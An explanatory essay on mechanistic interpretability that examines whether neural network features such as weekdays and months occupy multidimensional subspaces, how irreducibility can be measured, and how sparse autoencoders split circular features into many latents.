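# Multidimensional subspaces as units for decomposing neural network activations

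## Why might a feature need more than one direction?

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to recover the algorithms a trained neural network runs, mostly split the network's internal state into single directions and attach one meaning to each. One proposed alternative is to assign some meanings to a multidimensional subspace, such as a plane or a space of a few dimensions, and treat the whole subspace as one unit.

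An activation is the vector of numbers that a network computes at one layer for one token (a word or a piece of a word) or one patch of an image. Much of this work is on the residual stream of transformers, the architecture behind current language models. The residual stream is a running vector at each token position. Every layer takes this vector as input and adds its output to it. In GPT-2 small, an old language model that researchers still use for experiments, the residual stream has 768 entries, so each activation is a point in a 768-dimensional space.

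A direction in that space is a vector of length one. Multiplying an activation by this vector entry by entry and adding the products gives the activation's projection on the direction, a single number that measures how far the activation extends along it. Projecting on a plane takes two perpendicular directions and gives two numbers.

A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, such as the language of a text or the weekday a token names. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Michaud and colleagues, 2024) defines a feature as a function that maps a subset of inputs, those on which the feature is active, to points in a space of one or more dimensions. For example, the value of a number token is a one-dimensional feature that is active only on number tokens.

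### Superposition and the sparse autoencoder

Single neurons make poor units. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. We have even less reason to look at single coordinates in the residual stream. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) points out that one could apply a random invertible linear map to such vectors, undo it in the weights that follow, and have an identical model with completely different coordinates.

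One explanation for neurons with mixed meanings is superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has dimensions. An n-dimensional space has room for only n mutually perpendicular directions, but the number of *almost* perpendicular directions grows exponentially with n. If features use almost perpendicular directions, an active feature makes others look slightly active too. This interference does little harm when features are sparse, meaning that each is absent from most inputs. Elhage and colleagues tested the effect of sparsity in a toy network with five features and a two-dimensional state. When the features were dense, the network represented the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it represented four, as two opposed pairs. At 90%, it represented all five, as the corners of a pentagon.

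If activations are sparse sums of directions, one can try to recover the directions from a large sample of activations. Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, identify this with an older problem, sparse dictionary learning. The usual tool is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), which rebuilds each activation x as

x ≈ b + Σᵢ fᵢ(x) dᵢ

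Here b is a constant offset and the dᵢ are directions from a learned dictionary, which usually has far more directions than x has entries. The number fᵢ(x) measures how strongly direction i contributes. An encoder computes it as fᵢ(x) = ReLU(W(x − b) + c)ᵢ, where W and c are learned weights and offsets, and ReLU replaces negative values with zero. Training minimises the squared error of the reconstruction plus a penalty on the sum of the fᵢ(x), which pushes most of them to zero. Bricken and colleagues trained such autoencoders on 8 billion activations from a layer of 512 neurons, with dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 entries.

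Each unit of the dictionary, or latent, thus has one direction and one non-negative value. The formula does not link latents to one another. A researcher who interprets the latents one at a time will therefore describe the network as a list of one-dimensional features, whether or not that is a good description.

### Seven directions or one circle

A network could represent each day of the week as a vector along its own direction, with all seven directions at right angles. Any two days would then be equally far apart (√2 if each vector has length one), so the geometry would not encode that Tuesday comes just before Wednesday.

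The network could instead represent the days of the week as seven points on a circle in a plane, in calendar order and about 51° apart. Each day is then identified by two numbers, the cosine and sine of its angle. On a circle of radius one, neighbouring days are 0.87 apart and days three steps apart are 1.95 apart. Moving two days later is a 103° rotation, whatever the starting day. With seven perpendicular directions, the same operation has to send each direction separately to another.

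On the circle of weekdays, neither coordinate has a meaning of its own. If Monday is at angle zero, Tuesday and Sunday have the same cosine and differ only in their sine. We could also rotate the axes by any angle and describe the same circle with two different numbers. The simplest reason a feature might need more than one direction is that no choice of axes divides its meaning into two smaller meanings.

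Engels and colleagues found the weekdays and the months arranged in calendar order around circles in GPT-2 small and Mistral 7B. In *Spokes, not a Ring*, Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026) measured angles of 44° to 60° between consecutive days in Llama-3.1-8B, so the heptagon the days form in that model is slightly uneven.

A circle in a plot does not prove that a feature needs more than one direction, though. The corners of the pentagon in the toy network also lie on a circle, but they represent five unrelated features that share a plane. Seven unrelated features could form a heptagon in the same way. Engels and colleagues therefore require a multidimensional feature to be irreducible, which means that no rotation and shift turns it into independent parts or into parts that are never active together.

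### Which part of the linear hypothesis goes

Most work with directions rests on the linear representation hypothesis, which Engels and colleagues describe as historically combining two claims. The first is that every representation in a language model lies along a one-dimensional line, so a feature can only be more or less present. The second is that the model's state is a simple sparse sum of these representations. A recent survey, *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), still defines the hypothesis by assigning one direction to each property.

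The subspace proposal still treats activations as sums of features, but it no longer requires each feature to lie along a single line. Not everyone saw this at first, perhaps because an early version of the paper by Engels and colleagues was titled "Not all language model features are linear". The current title adds "one-dimensionally". In a footnote, they explain that their features are linear in that a low-dimensional linear subspace contains them, and non-linear only in that this subspace has more than one dimension.

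Their replacement is the multidimensional superposition hypothesis. For an input t, the activation is

x(t) = Σᵢ Vᵢ fᵢ(t)

The vector x(t) has d entries (768 in GPT-2 small). The index i runs over the features, of which there are many more than d. The value of feature i on this input, fᵢ(t), is a short list of dᵢ numbers, all zero when the feature is inactive, as most features are on most inputs. The matrix Vᵢ has d rows and dᵢ columns and maps those numbers into the activation space, where its columns span the feature's subspace. For the weekdays, V would have two columns, v₁ and v₂, and the feature's value would be (r cos θ, r sin θ), where θ represents the day and r the feature's strength. The feature would then contribute (r cos θ)v₁ + (r sin θ)v₂ to the activation. Other features active on the same token add their own terms, many of them perhaps along single directions. If every dᵢ equals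 one, the formula reduces to the earlier one, in which each feature has a single direction.

The formula requires each feature to be irreducible and the subspaces to be almost orthogonal to one another. Almost orthogonal means that, for some small δ, the dot product of unit vectors from any two different subspaces is at most δ in absolute value. The near-orthogonality condition extends superposition from directions to subspaces.

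Engels and colleagues call their hypothesis a stricter version of the old one, although it is also a generalisation. Any activation that fits the new formula can be written in the old form, because a term such as the weekday one above is a sum over two single directions. The old form leaves open how the coefficients depend on each other. The two weekday coefficients depend heavily on each other because both come from the same angle, and the new hypothesis requires this sort of dependence to stay inside one subspace. A good reconstruction of the activations is therefore not enough on its own to decide between the two hypotheses.

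### The shape and the space around it

The curve or surface that a feature's values trace is its manifold, which usually has fewer dimensions than the subspace that contains it. A circle, for example, is a one-dimensional manifold because one number, the angle, fixes a position on it, but the smallest flat space that contains it is a plane. A helix is also one-dimensional but needs three dimensions, and a curve that keeps bending in new directions can need many more.

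A circular feature needs a third direction when its intensity also varies. Engels and colleagues applied principal component analysis, which ranks perpendicular directions by how much the data vary along them, to their clusters of SAE latents. The circles usually appeared in the second and third components. The first component tracked intensity, which the plots showed as the circle's radius. The researchers suggest that the whole structure is best thought of as a cone, which is a two-dimensional surface (one number for the day, one for the intensity) in a three-dimensional subspace.

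The subspace may also need more dimensions than the shape seems to require. Neighbouring points on a manifold are nearly parallel vectors, and a network may have to separate them more than a plain circle would. Chris Olah, writing in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), suspects that manifolds bend through extra dimensions to do this, though he has only very preliminary toy experiments to support the idea. If he is right, what looks like noise around a clean circle could be part of the geometry, and a researcher who keeps only the circle's plane would discard it.

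### Linear without being one-dimensional

Olah wrote that note mainly to correct a definition he had helped to write. He admits that the wording in *Toy Models of Superposition* conflated features being one-dimensional with features behaving linearly in the mathematical sense. He now wants "linear" to refer only to mathematical linearity, which he defines by two properties. Composition as addition means that a network represents several features at once by adding their vectors. Intensity as scaling means that the more strongly a feature is present, the longer its vector becomes, without changing its direction.

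A multidimensional feature can have both properties, but they restrict its shape. For addition to work, it is enough that the feature's subspace is at least nearly orthogonal to those of other features, though Olah notes that the exact condition is more complicated. Scaling turns every point of the manifold into a ray from zero. Moving along a ray changes the feature's strength but not its meaning, which depends only on the angle. On the weekday circle, for example, a longer vector at Tuesday's angle must represent Tuesday more strongly.

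Olah thinks mathematical linearity matters much more than one-dimensionality, because a weight matrix acts on a sum term by term. One can therefore follow what a layer does with the weekday separately from what it does with the rest of the activation, whether the weekday is represented along a line or in a plane. He expects most interpretability work to adapt with little change if features turn out to be multidimensional, but he says "it's back to the drawing board" if representations are not linear in the mathematical sense.

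Because of these rays, older evidence that features are linear does little to show how many dimensions they have. A linear probe (a direction fitted to detect one property) trained to detect Tuesday will find Tuesday's ray, and adding a vector along that ray will push the model towards Tuesday, whether the ray stands alone or belongs to a circle. The distinction does matter for listing features, because a continuous manifold has infinitely many rays, none of them privileged, and a list of single directions for it would have no natural end.

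The small angles between neighboring days' rays make it harder to read a feature back out. The projection on Tuesday's ray is 1 for Tuesday but still about 0.62 for Monday and Wednesday. In the Anthropic note, Olah considers a third requirement, that a linear function should recover a feature's intensity up to some noise, but does not decide whether to adopt it. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) similarly distinguishes storing features linearly from reading them linearly. It proves that the number of features can grow exponentially with the number of neurons even when features must be both stored and read linearly, but the features it counts are one-dimensional.

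Olah proposes continuity as evidence that a set of rays is a single multidimensional feature. If "midnight on Tuesday" lay between Tuesday and Wednesday, that would favour one continuous feature over seven separate ones. Engels and colleagues found that "very early" and "very late" shifted weekdays towards neighbouring days in Mistral 7B. Gupta and colleagues reproduced the shift for clock times in Llama-3.1-8B, but it was at most 6.3°, and phrases such as "very rainy" produced shifts of similar size. When they moved the activation halfway to the next day along the circle, the model's predicted hour changed by less than 0.02 hours. This is fairly strong evidence that the arc between two days does not represent time of day, at least in that model.

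Gupta and colleagues' experiment on uncertainty fits the picture of rays better. They gave the model sentences that split confidence between two days, such as "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves." If the model averaged the two days' vectors, an even split between Monday and Wednesday would point at Tuesday, which is not one of the candidates. But the activations mostly stayed near the angle of one candidate day and moved inwards. At an even split, the mean radius was 21 to 27% smaller than for sentences that gave one day with certainty. This is roughly what we would expect if a feature's intensity changes the length of its vector but not the angle. So the weekdays may be seven rays in a plane, linear in Olah's sense and arranged in calendar order, with little meaning in the directions between them. Gupta and colleagues caution that a concept with only seven values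 is especially likely to look discrete, and they have not yet run these tests on a concept like colour.

### When length means something else

Some small networks depart even further from the claim that features are lines. In *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations*, Csordás, Manning and colleagues (2024) trained gated recurrent units (GRUs) to repeat random sequences of up to nine tokens from an alphabet of 30. A GRU reads a sequence one token at a time and carries a single state vector along. Even with only 64 numbers in that vector, the networks repeated 97% of sequences without error.

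Csordás and colleagues tested whether each position in the sequence has its own subspace of the state. They searched for such subspaces with a learned rotation and swapped their contents between two runs, which should change only the chosen tokens. The swap worked every time when the state had 1,024 numbers, but never when it had 64. In the smaller state, looking for subspaces that store pairs of neighbouring tokens raised the success rate only to 1%.

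The small networks used what Csordás and colleagues call an onion representation. A token's vector has much the same direction wherever the token occurs, but its length depends on the token's position. The network adds the first token to the state at a large scale, the second at a smaller one, and so on. To repeat the sequence, it outputs the token that dominates the state, receives that token back as input and removes its contribution, so that the next token dominates. Csordás and colleagues confirmed this by editing single tokens. They subtracted the old token's vector and added the new one's, both at the scale learned for that position, and the 64-number networks gave the intended output 87% of the time. When they held constant the parameters that make the scale depend on position, the figure fell to 21%.

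An onion state is still a sum of vectors, but it violates intensity as scaling, because lengthening a token's vector moves the token earlier in the sequence instead of making it more present. Subspaces don't help with this code, because the vectors for the same token at positions two and five lie along the same line. The code lets the network represent 30 tokens at nine positions with 30 directions, instead of the 270 it would need if each token had a separate direction at each position.

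It is unclear how much this should worry people who study language models. Only the smallest GRUs, with 48 or 64 numbers in the state, relied on the onion code alone, while the larger ones had linear subspaces for single tokens or pairs. The onion code's contents can also be accessed only in sequence, which suits a repetition task but not much else. Csordás and colleagues did not test transformers, but they suggest that a residual stream that has to hold a huge number of features in relatively few dimensions might be under similar pressure to compress.

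## How can an irreducible subspace be told from several features that are active together?

The irreducibility condition of Engels and colleagues rules out two ways simpler features can share a subspace. The features may be active on different inputs, as those in the toy network's pentagon mostly were, or they may be active together but vary independently.

### Separable features and mixtures

Let f be the feature's value, a point in a space of one or more dimensions, and consider only the inputs on which the feature is active. We can rotate and shift this space and then divide the coordinates into two groups:

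R f + c = (a, b)

Here R is a rotation, c is a constant shift, a contains the first few coordinates and b the others. In a plane, a and b are single numbers. The feature is reducible if some choice of R and c gives the joint distribution of a and b at least one of these forms:

separable: p(a, b) = p(a) p(b)

mixture: p(a, b) = w p₁(a) δ(b) + (1 − w) p₂(a, b), with 0 < w < 1

In the separable form, a and b are statistically independent. Engels and colleagues give the example of a place's latitude and longitude. Both are present whenever a text names a place, but they count as two features because, supposedly, neither predicts the other. In the mixture form, δ(b) means that b is exactly zero, so only a is active for a share w of the inputs. The two terms must not overlap. An example is the breed of a dog, with a separate direction for each breed.

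The paper describes the parts of a mixture as unable to be active at the same time, but its formula is weaker, because it allows a and b to both be nonzero in the second term. Any finite set of two or more points in a plane therefore satisfies the formula. Some line passes through at least one of the points and misses at least one, and the plane can be rotated and shifted so that this line becomes the axis b = 0. The points on the line then make up the first term, the points off it make up the second, and w is the share of inputs on the line. A perfect heptagon of weekdays would therefore count as a mixture under the formula. It would not count under the verbal description, which would require all seven points to lie on two perpendicular lines, because two such lines can pass through at most four of them.

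Noise causes the opposite problem, making reducible features look irreducible. Real activations scatter, so no positive share of them lies exactly on any line, and a dog breed feature would not count as a mixture even if each breed had its own direction. Noise breaks exact independence just as easily. For practical use, Engels and colleagues replace the two conditions with two indices that measure how nearly a feature satisfies each.

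### The separability index and the ε-mixture index

The separability index is the smallest mutual information between a and b that any rotation can achieve:

S(f) = min I(a; b)

Mutual information measures, in bits, how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. For quantities with finitely many values, I(a; b) = H(a) + H(b) − H(a, b), where the entropy H is −Σ p log₂ p over the possible values. Independent quantities have zero mutual information, so a low index means the feature is close to separable.

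The ε-mixture index is the largest share of inputs that fits into a thin band:

M_ε(f) = max P( |v·f + c| < ε √E[(v·f + c)²] )

The maximum runs over all vectors v and constants c. In a plane, v·f + c = 0 is a line, and the inequality describes a band around it. Because the square root is the typical size of v·f + c, the index does not depend on the scale of f. A high index means the feature is close to a mixture. Engels and colleagues set ε to 0.1 for the weekdays.

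They estimate both indices only for clouds of points in two dimensions. For the separability index, they centre the cloud, scale it so that its coordinates have an average variance of one, and clip it to a square with sides of length six. They then try 1,000 rotation angles. At each angle they sort the points into a grid of 40 by 40 cells, treat the share of points in each cell as its probability, and calculate the mutual information from

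I(a; b) = Σ p(a, b) log₂ [ p(a, b) / (p(a) p(b)) ]

The lowest of the 1,000 values is the estimate. For the mixture index, they search by gradient descent instead, which needs a smooth quantity, but the number of points in a band changes in jumps. They therefore give the band a soft edge, sharpen it gradually over 10,000 steps while adjusting v and c, and then count the points inside the final band with a hard edge. When a candidate feature has more than two dimensions, they apply both tests to several planes made from successive pairs of principal components and average the results.

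### Weekdays, perpendicular directions and seasons

If seven equally likely weekdays are evenly spaced around a circle, the joint entropy of the two coordinates is log₂ 7, or 2.81 bits. For most rotations of the circle, no two days have the same value on either coordinate. Each coordinate alone then determines the day, so the mutual information is 2.81 + 2.81 − 2.81 = 2.81 bits.

The rotation that comes closest to separating the coordinates puts one day, say Monday, on the a-axis. The other six days then form three pairs with equal values of a, and

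H(a) = 3 × (2/7) log₂(7/2) + (1/7) log₂ 7 ≈ 1.55 + 0.40 = 1.95 bits

The b coordinate still takes seven different values, so the mutual information is 1.95 + 2.81 − 2.81 = 1.95 bits. No angle can produce pairs on both axes, because no two chords of a regular heptagon are perpendicular. The separability index is therefore about 1.95 bits, and the weekdays are far from separable. The mixture index is 2/7, or 29%, because a line can pass through at most two points of a circle and, with ε at 0.1, the band is too narrow to include a third day.

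If each day of the week instead has its own perpendicular direction, the feature's value is a list of six zeros and a one. If v points along Monday's direction and c is zero, then v·f + c is zero on the other six days, a share of 6/7, or 86%. No other choice of v and c gives a larger share, because seven numbers cannot all be small compared with their own root mean square. The mixture index therefore clearly separates the circle from the seven directions.

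But this contrast comes partly from the number of dimensions. In a space of d dimensions, a flat subspace with one dimension fewer can pass through any d points, so n equally likely points score at least d/n (as long as some of them lie outside it). Seven days on a strongly bent curve that needed six dimensions would also score 6/7, even if they were in perfect order. If Olah is right that manifolds bend through extra dimensions to keep neighbouring values apart, this bending would raise their score on the mixture index and make them look more like mixtures.

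The separability index fails for the seasons. If the four seasons are equally likely and evenly spaced around a circle, they form a square. With the axes parallel to its sides, one coordinate separates winter and spring from summer and autumn, and the other separates winter and autumn from spring and summer. Each coordinate has one bit of entropy and the pair has two, so the mutual information is 1 + 1 − 2 = 0. By this index the seasons are perfectly separable, although they form a cycle just as the weekdays do. Advancing by one season is a quarter turn, which moves every line through the center onto a different line, so the new value of each coordinate depends on the old value of the other.

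The square is an extreme case, but the number of values affects the separability index of other cycles too. Twelve evenly spaced months have an index of about 1.58 bits, which is lower than that of the weekdays, because an even number of points can form pairs on both axes at once. This seems a poor reason to consider months a less genuine cycle. In Mistral 7B, the seasons may not be a separate feature, because Engels and colleagues found season words on the circle of months, with "winter" between December and January.

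### When is the split unique?

Statisticians used independence to divide signals into subspaces well before anyone applied it to language models. *Towards a general independent subspace analysis* (Theis) calls a random vector irreducible if no lower-dimensional part of it is independent of the rest. An irreducible vector in this sense is one that fails the separable condition, and the definition has no counterpart to the mixture condition. The paper proves that a random vector with finite covariance and no Gaussian component splits into irreducible, mutually independent parts in only one way, apart from the order of the parts and the choice of coordinates within each. *Uniqueness of linear factorizations into independent subspaces* (Gutch and Theis, 2012) states a uniqueness result that requires only finite covariance. So the question of which independent features share a subspace can have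 a definite answer that does not depend on the initial axes.

The guarantee does not hold when the parts are only approximately independent. Theis warns that a split into parts that are "as independent as possible" may not be unique and may depend on the algorithm. He applied three standard algorithms for finding independent directions to data made from a two-dimensional and a one-dimensional irreducible part, with 100 runs. No run recovered the original directions, but two of the algorithms found the correct subspaces. This is mildly encouraging for using tools built for single directions to find subspaces.

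Engels and colleagues point out that we can always rotate a Gaussian cloud so that its coordinates are independent. A two-dimensional feature with a Gaussian distribution is therefore always reducible, whatever it represents and however the network uses it. If the cloud is round, every rotation gives independent coordinates, so we can't use independence to tell which two features it splits into.

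Allowing only rotations, where Theis allows any invertible matrix, also causes a problem. *When are Post-hoc Conceptual Explanations Identifiable?* (2022) proves that if a linear map mixes independent factors, of which at most one is Gaussian, then any linear map that makes the results independent again must recover the original factors up to order and scale. A rotation cannot do this when the factors' original directions are not perpendicular, because it preserves angles and so cannot turn those directions into perpendicular axes.

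For example, take two independent features, each equally likely to be 0 or 1, along directions 60° apart. Their four combinations form a rhombus, and no rotation brings the mutual information below one bit, even though the features are independent. Oblique directions are likely to be common among the candidates, because Engels and colleagues group SAE directions by similarity, and for Mistral 7B they linked directions up to 60° apart. The usual remedy is whitening, a linear rescaling that removes all correlations and gives every direction the same variance. Theis whitens his data first, after which a rotation is enough to separate independent features. Engels and colleagues scale the whole cloud by a single number, which neither removes correlations nor equalizes the variances.

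Uniqueness theorems also exist for the rival view. In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) assume that each activation is a sum of at most K directions from a dictionary of M, with non-negative coefficients. They also assume that the features vary enough that, for every set of K features, the combinations of values that occur do not fit into finitely many lower-dimensional subspaces. They prove that any dictionary of the same size that describes the activations exactly with the same K must then be the original one, and that a smaller dictionary must use at least 2K directions for some activations.

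Weekdays do not meet this condition. Seven days at varying intensities lie on seven rays in a plane, so seven lines contain all of them. They can therefore be described exactly either with seven directions, only one of which is active at a time, or with two signed coordinates, which are usually both nonzero. The first description uses fewer active numbers but more directions. Peng and colleagues add that a dictionary cannot disentangle two features that always occur together. The separable condition can help in such cases because it compares the features' values and does not require either feature to be absent.

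### Dependence on the data

Both indices describe a probability distribution, so they change when the inputs change, even if the network stays the same. If only three of the seven days of the week appeared in the data set, equally often, the separability index would fall from 1.95 to 0.92 bits and the mixture index would rise from 2/7 to 2/3. With two days, the points would lie on a line and the feature would appear one-dimensional.

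*Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (2026) traces the circular arrangement of month representations to how often words occur near one another in the training data.

 

*Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* gives "ski" as an example of a seasonal word, since it appears more often near "December" than near "August", while "beach" does the reverse. Time of year affects the co-occurrence counts of many words at once. To test this, the researchers deleted all co-occurrences between month names from the statistics and added strongly seasonal words, and the months still formed a circle.

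Even a very simple network reproduces such circles. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026) trained autoencoders on lists of the words that occur together in short stretches of web text. The circular structure appeared in the trained weights, but also in a principal component analysis of the data alone. A high irreducibility score may therefore reflect a pattern in the text that the network has copied, and does not necessarily mean that the network uses the circle.

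The result also depends on which plane is tested. *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry* (2026) describes month vectors computed from co-occurrence counts in 17 million words of Wikipedia. In the first two principal components, the months go round a circle once. In the third and fourth, they go round twice, so January lands near July. If both circles were perfect, the separability index would be 1.58 bits for the first plane and 0.92 bits for the second, which would have only six distinct points. Neither value shows that the month determines the position on both circles, so a researcher who tested the planes separately could report two irreducible features instead of one four-dimensional feature.

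### Correlated properties and arbitrary thresholds

Distinct properties of the world are rarely independent. The paper uses latitude and longitude as an example of a separable feature, but almost all the land at 45° south is in Chile, Argentina or New Zealand, so knowing that a town is at that latitude narrows down its longitude a good deal. Strictly, then, the pair is not separable along those axes, but few people would call latitude and longitude a single indivisible property for that reason.

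Suppose a network represents two correlated yes-or-no properties as +1 or −1 on perpendicular axes. Each value is equally likely, and the properties agree on 80% of inputs. The separability index is then 0.28 bits. As agreement increases, the index rises to half a bit at about 89%, then falls because the points gather on a diagonal and the two properties become nearly identical. The index stays well below the 1.95 bits of the weekdays, so in this example a cut-off at one bit would tell the two cases apart. Properties with more values can share more information, and there is no reason to expect the same cut-off to work for them.

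*Who Guards the Guardians?* (2026), a study of how to evaluate learned representations, defines a measure that might help here: effective dimensionality, the number of factors that vary independently. A factor that is always the cube of another adds nothing to the count. Our two properties that agree 80% of the time can still differ, so their effective dimensionality is two. On a circle of fixed radius, one angle determines both coordinates, so the effective dimensionality is one. A plane with an effective dimensionality of one would suggest a single feature that curves, but the measure would not distinguish a two-dimensional feature that fills its plane from two separate features.

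Engels and colleagues do not set a cut-off, and they admit that their indices give a "possibly subjective" degree of reducibility. Their synthetic examples show how hard it would be to choose one. They call a minimum of 0.37 bits medium in one example, but in another they treat anything below 0.5 bits as a sign that a feature is probably separable. They consider a cloud with 18% of its points in the band unlikely to be a mixture and one with 26% likely to be a mixture, though they label the second cloud irreducible on the plot. If ε was 0.1 in those examples too, a perfect heptagon of weekdays, at 29%, would be wrongly classified as a likely mixture. A continuous circle would score about 22%, which agrees with their remark that continuity would lower the mixture index.

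The size of the grid cells also affects the separability index. A perfectly regular heptagon scores 1.95 bits because three pairs of days share a coordinate exactly. Gupta and colleagues measured a slightly uneven heptagon in Llama-3.1-8B. In a heptagon like that, a rotation can generally align only one pair exactly, so the exact minimum rises to about 2.52 bits. A grid with large enough cells removes this increase by placing nearly equal coordinates in the same cell.

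Small samples are a more serious concern. When there are few points, most of them are alone in their grid cell, which makes the coordinates look dependent. By a rough calculation, 100 points with independent coordinates would score about two bits on this grid, as much as the weekdays, and the formula does not correct for this. Rare features are the most likely to be affected.

Using the indices only to rank candidates avoids a cut-off but requires a rule for combining them. Changing that rule moved one of the three circles in GPT-2 from 28th to 105th place among 1,000 clusters. I think the indices are best used to decide which clusters to examine more closely.

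### Independence in the data and independence in the computation

Engels and colleagues acknowledge that their definition is purely statistical and involves no interventions. Olah, in the Anthropic note, asks whether a manifold has a privileged basis, a set of one-dimensional features that describe it especially naturally. The search over rotations looks for such a basis only in the distribution of activations. A round Gaussian cloud might have privileged axes, for instance because later layers read each coordinate separately, but the distribution would not reveal them.

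*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) lists statistical independence alongside two other criteria for a feature: that it changes between paired observations while other things stay fixed, or that its distribution shifts under an intervention. The paper treats choosing a criterion as specifying which features are interesting, and does not claim that any one criterion captures the true structure of reality. On this view, a subspace is irreducible only relative to a criterion, so two researchers may disagree about whether the seasons form an irreducible subspace without either being wrong about the network.

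*Mechanistic Independence* (2025) bases its criterion on the Jacobian of the function that turns hidden factors into observations. The Jacobian is the matrix of rates at which each output changes with each factor. Under one version of the criterion, two factors are independent if each affects at least one output that the other does not. Correlated factors can meet this condition because it applies to the function, so the two properties that agree 80% of the time could still count as separate.

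Engels and colleagues also considered a definition based on computation. It starts from a fixed set of prompts, such as the 49 questions of the form "Two days from Monday is", and a summary h of the model's output, such as the day with the highest score. Let M be the part of the model after the chosen layer, and P the projection on a subspace. The subspace is a representation space if, for every pair of prompts j and k,

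h(M((I − P)xⱼ + P xₖ)) = h(M(xₖ))

In other words, putting prompt k's content into the subspace, and leaving the rest of prompt j's activation alone, always produces prompt k's answer. The full activation space trivially satisfies this, so the interesting case is the smallest subspace that does. Such a space is reducible if it splits into two perpendicular subspaces, with projections P₁ and P₂, such that

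h(M(P₁x) + M(P₂x)) = h(M(P₁x + P₂x))

This means that we can run the rest of the model on each part separately, add the outputs, and get the same answer.

This definition does not depend on how often each weekday occurs, but it allows a representation to be irreducible only if later non-linear steps combine its coordinates. If everything after the layer were linear, the two sides would be equal for any split, and every multidimensional representation would be reducible, including a circle that the network only rotated by a fixed angle. The result also depends on the task, since a plane that the model needs for adding days might split when the prompts ask only whether a day falls on a weekend.

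Engels and colleagues chose the statistical definition because the computational one requires a specific set of prompts, which rules out an unsupervised search for features nobody has thought of. They later ran interventions to test whether Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B use the circles that represent weekdays and months.

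## What does an ordinary sparse autoencoder do with a multidimensional feature?

Each latent in a sparse autoencoder has a single direction, so the autoencoder needs several latents to represent a circle. One way is to use two perpendicular axes. Because latent activations cannot be negative, this takes four latents, one for each end of each axis, and two of them are active except where the circle crosses an axis. Another way is to place many latents around the circle and activate only the one nearest to the current point. Researchers call this tiling, because each latent covers a small part of the circle. Tiling takes up more of the dictionary but activates fewer latents per input, which the training objective favours.

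Engels and colleagues gave this argument in 2024 without proving it. They expected the sparsity penalty to discourage a two-direction solution and lead the dictionary to learn many directions for each irreducible feature. Two later theorems make the argument precise, one for a limit on the number of active latents and one for a penalty on their values.

### How many directions a fixed budget requires

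Suppose that a feature's subspace has d dimensions and that at most k latents may be active on the feature, with k below d. Dalili and Mahdavi (2026), in *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability*, ask how many directions the dictionary then needs. They consider the feature's values of length t and require each to lie within a distance ε of the span of some k directions. Their covering theorem gives a lower bound on the number of directions N:

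N ≥ C (t/ε)^((d−k)/k)

The constant C does not depend on ε. If k is at least d, then d directions are enough and the error is zero.

A rough count explains the exponent. There are at most N^k ways to choose k of the N directions. The points within ε of the span of one choice make up about (ε/t)^(d−k) of the sphere, because they must be close to zero along the remaining d − k dimensions. For the spans together to cover the feature, N^k (ε/t)^(d−k) must be at least some constant, and solving for N gives the bound.

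For a circle with one active latent, the exponent is 1, so ten times the accuracy takes ten times as many directions. If N lines through the centre are evenly spaced, the worst point on a circle of radius t is π/(2N) radians from the nearest line, and its error is t sin(π/(2N)). Keeping this error below 10% of the radius takes 16 lines, and keeping it below 1% takes 158. Two basis directions reconstruct the circle perfectly if both can be active at once. These counts assume that each direction can have a positive or negative coefficient. SAE latents can't be negative, so an SAE needs 32 latents for 10% error, 315 for 1%, and four for perfect reconstruction with two active at once.

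The bound grows quickly with dimension. For a six-dimensional feature, the exponent is 5 with one active latent, 2 with two and 1 with three. But the theorem assumes that the feature's values fill at least a small patch of the sphere in their subspace. A continuous circle does this, but seven isolated points for the days of the week do not, and seven latents can represent them exactly with one active at a time. A thin curve that bends through many dimensions does not fill a patch either. The number of directions needed to cover it with lines is roughly proportional to t/ε, regardless of how many dimensions it bends through. The rapid growth therefore applies to features that fill their subspaces, but the best-known examples are mostly curves.

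SAEs for language models usually have dozens of active latents per token, and nothing prevents two of them from representing one circle. Dalili and Mahdavi extend the theorem to activations that contain several features, but only when the *total* number of active latents is smaller than the dimension of the feature in question. A circle spans only two dimensions, so for circular features the extension applies to almost no realistic SAE.

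Their synthetic experiment is more informative. They trained TopK SAEs, which keep only the largest latents on each input, on sums of four features drawn from a set of 256. They then counted the latents that made up 90% of the contribution to each feature. With 64 active latents, features of 1, 4, 8 and 16 dimensions used about 2, 8, 18 and 32 latents. This is roughly 2d for a d-dimensional feature, as expected if each axis has one latent for each direction. When they cut the number of active latents to 32, the count for 16-dimensional features jumped to 647 and the explained variance within those features' subspaces fell from 93% to 47%, while four-dimensional features still used eight latents. Allowing too few active latents can therefore break up a feature, though in this experiment it did so only to the largest features.

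### Why an L1 penalty rewards extra directions

Many SAEs have no fixed budget and are instead trained with an L1 penalty on the sum of their latents' values. Dalili and Mahdavi also show that this penalty rewards extra directions even when a basis can reconstruct the feature perfectly.

Take perpendicular unit vectors v₁, …, v_d that span the feature's subspace, and an input h with coordinates h₁, …, h_d along them. The loss is

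½ ‖h − Σ aⱼ vⱼ‖² + λ Σ |aⱼ|

Because the vectors are perpendicular, we can choose each coefficient separately. The best choice is sign(hⱼ)(|hⱼ| − λ), or zero if |hⱼ| is below λ. The penalty thus makes every active coefficient too small by λ. If all the coordinates are larger than λ in absolute value, the reconstruction leaves a residual

r = λ Σ sign(hⱼ) vⱼ

Now add a unit vector w = Σ cⱼ vⱼ to the dictionary, and consider inputs whose coordinates have the same signs as the cⱼ. On these inputs w·r = λ Σ |cⱼ|. If we give w a small positive coefficient s and leave the others alone, the loss changes by

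½ s² − s (w·r) + λs = ½ s² − sλ (Σ |cⱼ| − 1)

The sum Σ |cⱼ| is greater than 1 unless w is a basis vector or the negative of one. When it is greater than 1, setting s = λ(Σ |cⱼ| − 1) lowers the loss by ½λ²(Σ |cⱼ| − 1)². Since s can stay at zero on all other inputs, the average loss falls even though w is already in the span of the basis vectors.

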